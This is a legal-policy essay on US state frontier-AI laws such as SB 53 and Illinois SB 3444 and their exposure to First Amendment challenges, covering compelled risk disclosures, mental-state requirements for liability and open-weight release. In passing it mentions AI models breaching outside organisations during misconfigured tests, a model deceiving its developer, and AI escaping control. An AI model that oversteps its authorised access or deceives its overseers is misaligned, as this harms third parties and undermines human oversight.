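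There is decent evidence that planning duties can change what companies do. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, Bennear (2007) studied state laws that required factories to plan how to reduce toxic pollution, though many of the laws didn't require them to carry out their plans. She estimated that the laws cut reported toxic releases by roughly 30 percent and that the effect faded after about six years. Writing a plan apparently led managers to notice cheap improvements they had overlooked. A developer required to write down how it would detect a stolen model might likewise notice cheap ways to improve its security.

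But those factories also had to report their toxic releases every year, so everyone could see whether pollution was falling. Catastrophes are too rare to provide that kind of feedback. A developer with poor safeguards may go years without an accident, and its record will look the same as a careful competitor's.

Oil refining is closer to frontier AI in that serious explosions are rare and very destructive. Since 1992, federal rules have required American refineries to analyse their hazards, write operating procedures and investigate incidents. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured about 180. BP had the required procedures on paper, but the Chemical Safety Board, the federal body that investigated, found serious failures in how the company managed safety. It also found that regulators had rarely done the thorough inspections that might have exposed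 those failures.

Britain adopted a stricter form of management-based regulation for offshore oil after the Piper Alpha platform burned in 1988, killing 167 people. An operator must submit a safety case, a detailed argument that it has controlled its major hazards, and can't run the installation until the regulator accepts the safety case. The operator must also reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. It still chooses its own methods, but the regulator can reject its plan and has a legal test for doing so.

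Outcomes are hard to measure, which is a good reason not to set a numerical limit on catastrophic risk but doesn't justify letting each developer decide what counts as adequate. Legislators could keep SB 53's framework and require its precautions to be reasonable given the risks the developer has found. Courts hold doctors and engineers to that kind of standard without a numerical limit.

### Which outcome standards would burden speech?

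Whether an outcome standard could survive a free-speech challenge depends mostly on the outcome it sets. Security is the easiest case. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) describes five levels of protection, from stopping amateurs to resisting the most capable states. A legislature could require a large developer to protect its unreleased weights well enough to stop a professional criminal group, and have independent testers attempt a break-in. This would not restrict what the developer publishes or what its models discuss, so a First Amendment claim would have very little basis.

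A standard for controlling AI agents would be nearly as safe from a free-speech challenge. A state could require developers to show, before giving an agent access to outside networks, that it stays within its authorised targets and that staff can shut it down quickly. That regulates what a system does to other people's computers. Some developers would object that agents also write and converse. In reply, the state could cite *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), in which the Supreme Court let New York close a bookshop because customers were using it for prostitution, and refused to apply First Amendment scrutiny just because the shop also sold books.

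The old RAISE ban on releasing unreasonably risky models is harder to assess because it combined several kinds of harm. It was closer to a negligence rule than to strict liability, the Future of Privacy Forum's label for it, because a developer that had taken sensible precautions could defend its decision to release a model. A court should treat the ban as a rule about conduct if the risk is that a model will hack into hospitals on its own, but the free-speech objections are much stronger if the risk is that it will explain how to spread anthrax.

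A legislature could put those risks in separate clauses. One would forbid the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk of autonomous cyberattacks or of escaping control, and the other would cover expert help in making weapons. If a court struck down the weapons clause, a severability provision like those in SB 53 and the RAISE Act should keep the other in force. The first clause would still need careful drafting, because a developer might be able to comply with it only by changing what its model says. xAI made a similar argument against Colorado's duty of care.

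Concern about free-speech challenges therefore explains the lack of an outcome standard much better for weapons advice than for the other dangers. A ban on expert help with a pathogen regulates content, however carefully a legislature words it. But legislatures have hardly any First Amendment reason to let developers choose how well to guard their model weights, or how reliably they can stop an agent that is attacking someone else's network.

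## Can a state still make developers publish their risk assessments?

California, New York and Illinois leave most safety decisions to developers and rely largely on publication to expose the bad ones. A law that makes a company publish its opinions compels speech, so it can be challenged under the First Amendment even though it doesn't ban anything. In November 2026, a federal appeals court found that a California climate law of this kind is probably unconstitutional, and parts of SB 53 resemble that law.

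### Facts and forecasts in the climate case

*Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* challenges two statutes that Governor Newsom signed in October 2023. SB 253, by Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53, requires companies with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million, the same threshold as in SB 53, to publish a report every two years on the financial risks they face from climate change and how they are responding. The court estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

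In August 2025, a trial judge refused to block either law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups appealed to the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal trial courts in California and eight other western states. On 9 November 2026, the Ninth Circuit partly reversed the trial judge by two votes to one.

Judge Jacqueline Nguyen's majority opinion upheld, for now, the duty to report emissions from a company's own operations and from the energy it buys. She classed these reports as commercial speech, which roughly means speech tied to a business transaction. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), she did so because the figures are factual, concern the company's own operations, and matter to investors. She wrote that they "function like product warnings in capital markets", and that no company has to accept blame for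 its emissions or endorse the state's climate policy. The court applied intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether the more lenient Zauderer standard was available. It also gave weight to studies in which similar reporting had cut emissions by about 7 to 8 percent.

SB 253 would also require companies to report the emissions of their suppliers, customers and others outside the company. The majority thought this had too little to do with a company's own business to be commercial speech, so it applied strict scrutiny, which the requirement failed. A company would have to collect the figures from other firms or estimate them from industry averages. As Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains, the court doubted that either method was accurate enough to justify the burden when the state could make its own estimates.

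SB 261's climate-risk reports failed strict scrutiny too, although they are about the reporting company itself. The majority objected that a company would have to predict uncertain events, such as new legislation, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and judge how climate change should affect its strategy. The majority considered these subjective judgments on a politically contested subject. The court thought California could have encouraged voluntary disclosure or regulated emissions directly instead.

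Judge Mark Bennett dissented in part and would have blocked all of SB 253. According to National Law Review, he argued that a report on emissions does not become commercial speech just because investors might find it useful. If courts adopted that view, states would struggle to defend even factual disclosures whose main purpose is to inform the public.

The ruling is preliminary. The trial court still has to decide the case, and whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without the duty to report other firms' emissions. Any petition for a rehearing was due by 23 November unless the court extended the deadline. The Dispute Index listed none when it updated its page that day, but a later filing is possible. The business groups may also return to the Supreme Court. The Climate Litigation Database's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Sanchez* records that they asked the Court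 for an emergency order in November 2025. They withdrew the request when the Ninth Circuit put SB 261 on hold.

### xAI's challenge over training data

The Ninth Circuit is also considering a disclosure law written for AI developers. California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to publish a summary of their training data, but not the data itself. According to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*, the summary's topics include where the datasets came from, who owns them, how large they are, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material.

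xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, arguing that the law compels speech and takes trade secrets without compensation. On 5 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. On trade secrets, he found the company's claims too "generalized" and "abstract" to show that its datasets differed from competitors' in ways that deserved protection. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries without suing.

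xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. California answered that the law advanced "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Weld (2026), in *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. That is the language of intermediate scrutiny. At the hearing on 18 November, the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case and cited recent Ninth Circuit rulings in favour of disclosure laws on climate and drug prices, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, describes. The court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

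The drug-price case is probably the Ninth Circuit's *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), which rejected a challenge to an Oregon law that makes drug companies disclose their pricing strategy. Judge Bea dissented because he considered the disclosure non-commercial speech. The ruling helps a state that wants to compel more than numbers, since a pricing strategy includes a company's reasons. But explaining prices the company sets itself is still quite different from forecasting a catastrophe.

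If xAI loses, developers will probably have to keep publishing facts about their own products, but the legal position of risk assessments will be much the same. The size of a dataset is a fact, like a company's own emissions. A win for xAI on free-speech grounds would do more damage to AI safety law, because it would cast doubt on even the factual parts of SB 53.

### Which of SB 53's disclosures are exposed?

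The *Sanchez* opinion is about climate reports, so we can only infer how courts would apply it to SB 53. It distinguishes statements about a developer's own product from statements about someone else's conduct, and statements of fact from predictions. Both distinctions seem likely to matter, and the last column of the table applies them.

| Disclosure under SB 53 | Who receives it | What kind of statement it is | Inferred position after *Sanchez* |
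|---|---|---|---|
| Report of a critical safety incident | The state's emergency office | Mostly fact | Probably lawful |
| How the developer protects unreleased weights | The public, with sensitive details removed | Fact | Probably lawful |
| Results of tests on a new model | The public, in summary | Fact, until the developer interprets them | Probably lawful |
| Assessment of the catastrophic risk from a new model | The public, in summary | Prediction | Open to a serious challenge |
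| How the developer decides that its precautions are adequate | The public, in the safety framework | A procedure, or a value judgment, depending on how courts read the duty | Uncertain; very exposed if the developer must defend its conclusion |

A single report can contain both facts and predictions. For example, a developer might report that its model completed 12 of 20 laboratory tasks, then predict from that result that a novice could now make a particular pathogen. Two honest scientists could read the same test results and disagree about the prediction. Even an incident report can require some judgment, for instance about whether a model's deception of its developer materially increased catastrophic risk.

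California has a reasonable argument that SB 53 mostly compels descriptions. A large developer must explain in its framework how it approaches each topic, and it could address whether its precautions are adequate by naming the committee that reviews them and the evidence the committee sees. When it releases a model, it must summarise the risk assessments it carried out under that framework. The state could argue that it is requiring the developer to report work it has already done rather than give opinions on the future of AI.

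A challenger would argue that SB 261 also covered procedures, and the Ninth Circuit still found the whole law likely unconstitutional. Mondaq's *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument*, written before the ruling, notes that companies would have had to choose assumptions, time horizons and thresholds even when they started from facts. A frontier developer makes similar choices when it decides how much help with a weapon is too much. SB 53 also requires the developer to have a framework for assessing catastrophic risk, so the developer can't avoid disclosure by never making an assessment.

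The factual disclosures aren't completely safe either. The majority in *Sanchez* accepted a company's emissions figures as commercial speech partly because investors use them. But SB 53 is meant to protect everyone, and the victims of a pandemic may not be the developer's customers or investors, so California would have to show that the disclosures also inform some transaction, such as a hospital's choice of a model or an insurer's decision to cover its developer. This shouldn't be hard, but the state would do better to put the evidence on record before someone sues.

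*Sanchez* doesn't bind courts in New York or Illinois, which belong to other federal circuits. Judges there could find Nguyen's reasoning persuasive, adopt Bennett's stricter view, or be more lenient toward the states. In California, SB 53's severability provision should keep the incident reports and security duties in force if a court blocks the risk assessments. But the dispute over what remains of SB 253, which also has a severability provision, suggests that the state may still have to argue that those requirements survive.

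### Is a risk assessment a product warning?

California's best reply to a challenge starts from Nguyen's comparison between emissions figures and product warnings. SB 261 made companies predict how climate change might affect them. An AI developer predicts how its own product might affect other people, as drug and ladder makers do when they warn of injuries that haven't happened yet. A developer also publishes its assessment when it releases a model to customers, so the assessment is more closely tied to a sale than the climate reports that companies post on their websites every two years.

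A law can require companies to make statements about the future without being unconstitutional. Federal securities rules have long required listed companies to describe the main risks to their business, and much of what they write is prediction. SB 53 also doesn't dictate what developers must conclude, so a developer that thinks its model is harmless can publish that view, provided it isn't misleading.

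The reply has two weaknesses. First, SB 261 also let companies write their own answers, and that didn't save the law. Second, courts have protected companies from having to give warnings about risks that experts dispute. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), the Ninth Circuit stopped California from requiring a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate because most regulators did not accept that it causes cancer. California had supplied the wording, so that requirement burdened speech more than SB 53 does. But if regulators' disagreement over one chemical made a warning controversial, disagreement over whether AI systems could escape human control probably would too.

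Comparing a risk assessment to a product warning works better for some risks than for others. A developer can test whether a model finds and exploits weaknesses in a copy of a hospital's network, so a warning that it might do the same to a real one stays close to the evidence. An estimate of the chance that a future model will deceive its developers and cause a disaster is much harder to present as a product warning. A legislature that wants its disclosure duties to survive a free-speech challenge should tie each one to a named model and a specific danger, and should not ask developers whether AI in general threatens humanity.

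If a court did apply strict scrutiny, California's main difficulty would be showing that its law is narrowly tailored. The *Sanchez* majority said that California could regulate emissions directly instead of making companies write about climate risk. An AI developer could similarly argue that California should have imposed a direct duty, such as a security standard for model weights, before it compelled anyone to publish a forecast.

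That argument would be weaker for help with weapons, because a direct ban on dangerous answers would restrict speech more than a published assessment does. California would also need evidence that publishing assessments makes catastrophe less likely. It had studies to support requiring companies to report their own emissions, but the court found no adequate evidence that SB 261 would reduce emissions. There can be no comparable measurements for AI catastrophes, because none has happened, so California would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as cases where developers fixed problems that outside readers found in their assessments.

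### What the public loses if only facts are left

The public can learn little about catastrophic risk from a developer's clean incident record, whereas it can learn a good deal about climate harm from emissions data, because each tonne adds to warming. A developer's own assessment of what its model might do is the most useful thing it could tell the public before release, but it is also the statement most open to a constitutional challenge.

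Other people could make some of these predictions. If a developer published its full test results, independent biologists could say whether the model would help a novice. But they would often lack evidence that the developer has, because a developer can run a model without its safeguards and watch experts use it for weeks. The developer can also have good reasons to keep the details private, since a list of the pathogen questions that a model answers well would help an attacker. The developer would therefore often have the best evidence, but it would not have to say what that evidence means.

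A facts-only rule would also give developers a reason to test narrowly. A developer that had to publish its test results but did not have to interpret them could run tests its model is sure to pass, report the scores accurately, and let readers assume the model is safe. The state could reduce this problem by specifying the tests, though it would have to revise them often. SB 53's ban on misleading statements would be less useful, because the attorney general could not sue over an assessment the developer never published.

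The *Sanchez* majority's preferred alternative, voluntary disclosure, would fill part of the gap as long as developers want to cooperate. Anthropic, for example, publishes risk reports under its own policy. But a developer can stop publishing when a report would be embarrassing, which is when the public would most want to read it.

### Filing assessments in confidence

A state could instead require developers to send their risk assessments to an official who keeps them secret. SB 53 already does this in part. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses in-house, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The state's public records law does not apply to these summaries or to incident reports.

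Confidential filing burdens speech less than publication does, because the developer doesn't have to state a contested opinion publicly. Governments have also long collected such information in confidence. Banks, for example, give their supervisors forecasts of how much they would lose in a severe recession. A developer may also be franker in a confidential filing, and can include details that would be dangerous to publish.

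Keeping risk assessments confidential does not solve the constitutional problem, at least in the Ninth Circuit. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the court considered a California law that required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material. The businesses had to give the assessments to the attorney general on request, and the law kept them confidential. The court still found the requirement likely unconstitutional, because it compelled businesses to give opinions about harmful content and pressed them to censor it for the state.

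In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the court also found that a similar duty likely violated the First Amendment, even though companies sent their reports to an official. The law required social media companies to tell the state how they defined and dealt with categories such as hate speech and disinformation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment*. The state published those reports, so the case is weaker evidence about confidential filing than *NetChoice* is.

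Both laws required companies to give their views on other people's lawful speech. Assessing whether a model might break into a power company's network does not involve censoring anyone, and California could use that difference to defend confidential filing. Assessing whether a model explains too much about viruses is closer to *NetChoice*, because the obvious response to a bad result is to make the model say less. So confidential filing is probably legally safer than publication for every kind of catastrophic risk, but by a smaller margin for weapons advice than for autonomous attacks.

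Letting developers file their risk assessments secretly with the state would make the law safer from a free-speech challenge, but independent scientists couldn't point out mistakes in the assessments, and customers and investors couldn't use them to choose between developers. The benefit would depend on whether officials understood the assessments and could act on them, and SB 53 gives officials no express power to stop a release. A secret filing is far more useful to a regulator that can reject a company's plans, as Britain's offshore safety authority can.

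Voters would also find it hard to tell whether officials had ignored a warning. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, but it will combine and anonymize the information, so readers won't learn which developers were involved. A state could tell the public more without making developers publish their own predictions. It could require them to publish test results and file their full assessments in confidence, then have its own experts publish a judgment about each model. The First Amendment does not stop a government from giving its own opinion, though California would need to hire people who can assess the models.

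Confidential files can leak, too. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities give the attorney general the names of their major donors. The state had promised to keep the names secret, but trial evidence showed it had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of the forms on its website. If a state made a similar mistake with a developer's assessments, attackers could learn which model to steal and what it can do.

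## Which developers escape when liability requires knowledge?

A state can also wait for a disaster and then hold the developer liable, without requiring it to publish anything. But if a model caused the harm by what it told someone, the penalty still falls on speech, and courts often protect speakers by requiring proof of their state of mind. Writing such a requirement into an AI law makes the law more likely to survive a free-speech challenge, but it also lets off developers who didn't know what their models could do.

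### Why courts look at a speaker's state of mind

From 2014 to 2016, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met. In some of them he imagined her death. Colorado convicted him by showing that a reasonable person would find the messages threatening. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) that this was not enough. The First Amendment doesn't protect true threats, but the majority worried about lawful speech close to the line. People may stay silent because they misjudge where the line is, fear that a court will misjudge it, or fear the cost of a trial. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. Requiring the state to prove a guilty state of mind gives lawful speakers less to fear.

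An AI developer that had to pay whenever an answer helped a criminal might likewise make its model refuse every question about virology, including those from vaccine researchers.

The Court described four mental states, from the hardest to prove to the easiest:

- Purpose means wanting the result.
- Knowledge means being aware that the result is practically certain.
- Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk.
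- Negligence means being unaware of a substantial risk that one should have noticed.

The Supreme Court chose recklessness as the mental state required to punish threats. A stricter requirement would have excused people who had knowingly endangered others, while adding little protection for lawful speech. Incitement cases require intent because incitement is so close to political protest.

Sometimes a state can require even less than recklessness. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974), Elmer Gertz, a Chicago lawyer, sued over a magazine article that falsely called him a communist. The U.S. Supreme Court held that states may choose their own standard when private individuals sue for libel, "so long as they do not impose liability without fault". The holding doesn't use the word negligence, but according to a teaching text from Oxford University Press, five justices accepted it as enough.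 The Court reasoned that private people have little chance to answer a lie in public and haven't sought public attention. Victims of a pandemic have an even stronger claim, since they can't reduce the harm by replying.

However, *Gertz* was about false statements of fact, which the Court thought had no constitutional value, whereas instructions for growing a pathogen are dangerous because they are accurate. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed a suit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers, but the publisher had conceded for the purposes of the ruling that it intended murderers to use the book. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit rejected a negligence claim by readers who had relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms and eaten poisonous ones. A cautious legislator would therefore require at least recklessness for harm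 caused by a model's answers. A lower standard may be possible if courts treat those answers as commercial speech, which *Counterman* describes as less easily chilled.

None of this applies when an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network, because a state that punishes the developer's carelessness is regulating conduct, as it does when it punishes careless drivers.

### Three developers and one disaster

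Suppose three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, release equally capable models, and each model guides a novice through making a pathogen that kills 60 people. Alder tested its model before release, found that it could do this, and released it unchanged. Birch's biologists suspected that its model could too, but its managers skipped the test. Cedar thought of its model as a coding assistant and never considered biology.

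| What the state must prove | Alder (tested) | Birch (suspected) | Cedar (never considered it) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent to cause harm | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes |
| Knowledge of the danger | Liable | Escapes | Escapes |
| Recklessness | Liable | Liable | Escapes |
| Negligence | Liable | Liable | Liable |

Cedar is negligent only if a reasonable developer would have thought about biology. That shouldn't be hard to prove in 2026, when three state laws on frontier models mention biological weapons.

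Alder's position is less certain than the table suggests, because it depends on what the legislature says a developer must know. Alder knew that its model could help someone make a pathogen, but it was not practically certain that anyone would use it that way. A law requiring knowledge of the harm itself would therefore let all three companies escape liability. A knowledge requirement does little to address misuse by outsiders unless knowing about the capability is enough to make a developer liable.

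If Alder had instead added filters after its test and honestly believed they would work, it would be hard to call the company reckless. It would have responded to the risk, even if the filters were poor. Only a negligence rule would let a court decide whether the filters were good enough. A well-run laboratory would probably defend itself this way, so a recklessness rule may also miss some developers who knew a great deal about the risks.

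### The reward for not testing

A knowledge rule gives a developer a financial reason not to look for danger. Let p be the chance that a new model is dangerous, h the chance that a dangerous model causes a disaster, and D the damages the developer would then pay. Under a negligence rule, the expected liability from releasing the model untested is p × h × D. Testing costs c and fixing any danger found costs F, so the expected cost of testing and fixing is c + p × F.

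In an illustrative case, p is 10 percent, h is 2 percent, D is $20 billion, c is $5 million and F is $200 million. Under negligence, the expected cost is $40 million without the test and $25 million with it, so the developer tests. Under a knowledge rule, the untested model carries no liability, so the developer saves $25 million by not testing. A recklessness rule gives Birch the same reason to test as negligence does, because Birch already suspects the danger, but it still gives Cedar no reason to test.

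The chemical industry offers a precedent. Wendy Wagner argued in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) that liability law discouraged manufacturers from studying the long-term safety of their products, since victims could seldom prove their cases without that research. AI developers do have reasons to test outside the courts, such as customers who ask for the results and staff who don't want to cause a catastrophe. So requiring knowledge for liability wouldn't end testing, but it would be most likely to discourage the tests that a company expects to fail.

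### Reaching a developer that did not look

The most direct remedy is a duty to test. If Birch and Cedar have to run a competent test before release, they will usually find what Alder found, and a knowledge rule will then apply to them too. This duty makes the law only slightly easier to challenge on free-speech grounds, because running a test is mostly conduct. A developer could object to having to examine its model's answers for dangerous ideas, but that objection has almost no force against a test of whether an agent breaks into networks.

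The duty to test needs a serious penalty. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation would not deter a company that saves $25 million by skipping a test. The tests also have to be good. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a draft federal statute, would make large developers publish their evaluation methods and the limits of those methods. This would help outsiders recognise a weak test, but the draft sets no minimum standard for tests.

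Constructive knowledge treats a developer as knowing what it should have known. A statute that says "knew or should have known" covers all three companies. But it is effectively a negligence rule, and it gives up most of the protection a knowledge requirement offers in a speech case. *Counterman* rejected that kind of objective standard for threats. A state would have to rely on *Gertz* and hope that courts extend it from false statements to dangerous true ones.

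Willful blindness is a narrower standard, which requires that a defendant believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), where a company had copied a rival's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Court allowed a jury to treat the company as if it had known of the rival's patent. Arner (2011), writing for the law firm Finnegan, notes that the Court found "deliberate indifference to a known risk" insufficient.

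Cedar escapes entirely under this standard, and Birch might well escape too. Birch's managers may have put the danger at 10 percent, which is alarming for a pandemic but isn't a high probability. They may also have simply let the release date arrive without doing anything to avoid learning the truth. An email cancelling the test because "we don't want this on file" would make the case against Birch much stronger.

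Covering willful blindness weakens a law's defence against free-speech challenges the least, because speech law already contains a similar standard. In *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld a libel verdict against a newspaper that hadn't interviewed a key witness or listened to a tape it had been given. The Court said that purposefully avoiding the truth can show recklessness about it, although failing to investigate is not enough on its own.

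A legislature could also presume that a developer who skipped a standard test knew what it would have shown, unless the developer proved otherwise. This would cover Birch and Cedar and remove the incentive to skip the test. But the Supreme Court has been suspicious of making speakers prove their innocence since *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), when it struck down a California rule that made taxpayers prove they did not advocate overthrowing the government.

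A softer version would allow but not require a jury to infer knowledge from the skipped test. *Smith v. California* offers some support for this, because the Court left open whether a state might sometimes make a bookseller investigate a book further or explain why he hadn't. A duty to test combined with this permissive inference seems the best compromise for weapons advice, since the state would still have to prove what the developer knew.

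### What the bills require

Texas has enacted the strictest mental-state requirement of the laws discussed here. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) prohibits developing or deploying an AI system "in a manner that intentionally aims to incite or encourage" self-harm, harm to others or crime. Alder, Birch and Cedar all comply, because none of them wanted anyone to make a pathogen. For other wrongs, including impairing constitutional rights, the act requires "sole intent", so a developer that also wanted to make money might have a defence.

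The rest of the act is also lenient toward developers. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and a developer has 60 days to fix a violation after receiving notice. The attorney general can't seek a penalty over a system that nobody has deployed, which excludes accidents during training. The act also provides that no one may read it as imposing a requirement that harms free speech.

One clause in the Texas act does encourage testing, by exempting a defendant from liability for a violation it discovers through testing, including red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. But a test can show a company what its model does, not what its managers intended, so the clause has little effect in a law about intent. It may be left over from an earlier version. National Law Review reports that the first draft resembled Colorado's original act, which imposed duties of care, and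 that the final version came after President Trump's January 2025 order favouring deregulation.

Illinois considered a bill, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444, 2026), that would shield a frontier developer from liability for critical harms if it "did not intentionally or recklessly cause" them and had followed a published safety protocol. The shield would cover AI agents' actions as well as speech, because the bill defined critical harms as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or from a model's autonomous criminal conduct.

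The protocol had to summarise the developer's tests, so a company that had never considered catastrophe couldn't easily qualify for the shield. But a developer was exempt from the publication duties if it did not "reasonably foresee any material difference" between its new model and one it had already evaluated. The shield would have been most useful to a company that ran an easy test, passed it and honestly believed its model was safe.

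OpenAI supported the bill, saying it would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses have the technology. The best case for such a shield is that a developer facing ruinous claims over misuse it couldn't foresee may withhold a useful model. Two law professors quoted in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) disagreed. Anat Lior said that the law on highly dangerous activities usually disregards the defendant's state of mind, and Gabriel Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". Anthropic opposed the bill too. It wanted to pair transparency with "real accountability", according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*.

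Cutinello, who covered a hearing for The Daily Line, an Illinois political news service, quotes a witness who said that liability for ideas AI produces "would undoubtedly violate the First Amendment". But OpenAI's published reasons for supporting SB 3444 didn't mention speech. The Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page.

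SB 53's ban on misleading statements is stricter than a knowledge rule, because its good-faith exception covers only statements that were also "reasonable under the circumstances". If Cedar announced, without checking, that its model couldn't help anyone make a pathogen, the statement would be honest but probably not reasonable, so the exception wouldn't protect it. Cedar could avoid this liability by not making the announcement.

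Two federal drafts from 2026 could, if passed, make developers liable for dangers they did not know about. Senator Marsha Blackburn's March draft would expose developers to negligence and strict liability claims (Stone, 2026, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*). A September draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

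### How often would a frontier developer not know?

Requiring knowledge may block few claims against the leading companies. They test for the best-known dangers and publish many of the results, so a plaintiff trying to prove knowledge would often start with the developer's own report. SB 53 also makes ignorance harder to claim by requiring large developers to give certain employees an anonymous internal channel for warnings about catastrophic risk. Directors and officers must generally receive those warnings every quarter, so they would struggle to deny knowing about a risk described in one they had read.

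Today's testing habits developed under ordinary negligence law, which doesn't generally protect developers just because they don't know about a risk. If liability required knowledge, a company's lawyers would have a reason to discourage its most revealing tests, or at least to keep the conclusions vague.

Even a conscientious developer can be wrong about its model. A test may miss an ability that users later find with a better prompt or extra software. The developer then has a clean report and doesn't know about the danger. A negligence rule would at least let a court ask whether the test was good enough.

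Accidents are the clearest case of real ignorance. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. A developer in that position may know that its model can hack, which is why it is running the test, but not that the test environment is connected to the internet. It would escape liability under a rule that requires knowledge of the specific danger.

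Newer companies are also less likely to know about their models' dangers. A start-up that adapts someone else's model for customer service may employ no biologists and never check what information about viruses the model can provide. Many such companies fall below the compute and revenue thresholds in state safety laws, so those laws don't require them to check, and a rule that bases liability on knowledge doesn't penalise them for failing to do so.

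A legislature can set different standards of fault for different harms. It could require proof of recklessness when a model's answers help someone build a weapon, but only proof of negligence when an agent attacks a network or a thief steals poorly guarded weights.

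## Why is the release of open weights the widest gap?

A developer can lose control of its model's weights by publishing them, as well as through theft. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on communications policy, lists Meta, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the developers that have released such models, though not always their most advanced ones.

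A developer that runs a model on its own computers can watch for suspicious requests, close an account or switch the model off. It gives up these options when it publishes the weights. Anyone who downloads them can also remove the safeguards trained into the model. No court order can recall the copies, so a state that wants to prevent harm has to act before publication, when the free-speech objection is strongest.

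### Are model weights speech?

Several groups have told the government that the First Amendment limits what it can do about open models. They include the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, in its comments to NTIA (CDT, 2024), and the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024). The argument usually starts from two cases about encryption.

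In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. He wanted to publish its source code, the text that programmers write and read. The State Department classed the program as a munition and told him he needed a licence. In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three judges held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations, and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. The majority wrote that much software "surely is not" expressive and took no position on object code, the string of ones and zeros that a computer runs. The dissenting judge thought exporting encryption code was closer to conduct than to speech, since most people want the code for what it does.

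*Bernstein* has less legal force than its fame suggests, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion on 30 September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The dispute ended before that panel ruled. The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) is the stronger precedent because it still binds federal trial courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. Officials let him export a printed textbook chapter containing such code but told him he needed a licence for the electronic version. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code. It also held that, under intermediate scrutiny, judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's interest, and the government must show that the harms it fears are "real, not merely conjectural".

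People can't read model weights the way they read source code. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, illustrates this with a toy model. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow its source code, but its weights are a list of numbers that even a skilled engineer can't interpret without running the model or analysing it with other software. He concludes that weights are mainly instructions to a machine, like object code. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, agree and describe sharing weights as conduct.

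A defender of open release can reply that scientists do exchange weights as objects of study. A university group might train a small model to show how deception arises, then publish the weights so that others can check the finding. Rozenshtein answers this kind of argument with an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. Handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that doesn't make padlocks speech. This is a good answer to a company releasing a product, but it is less convincing against the university group, whose weights are part of the evidence for a published argument.

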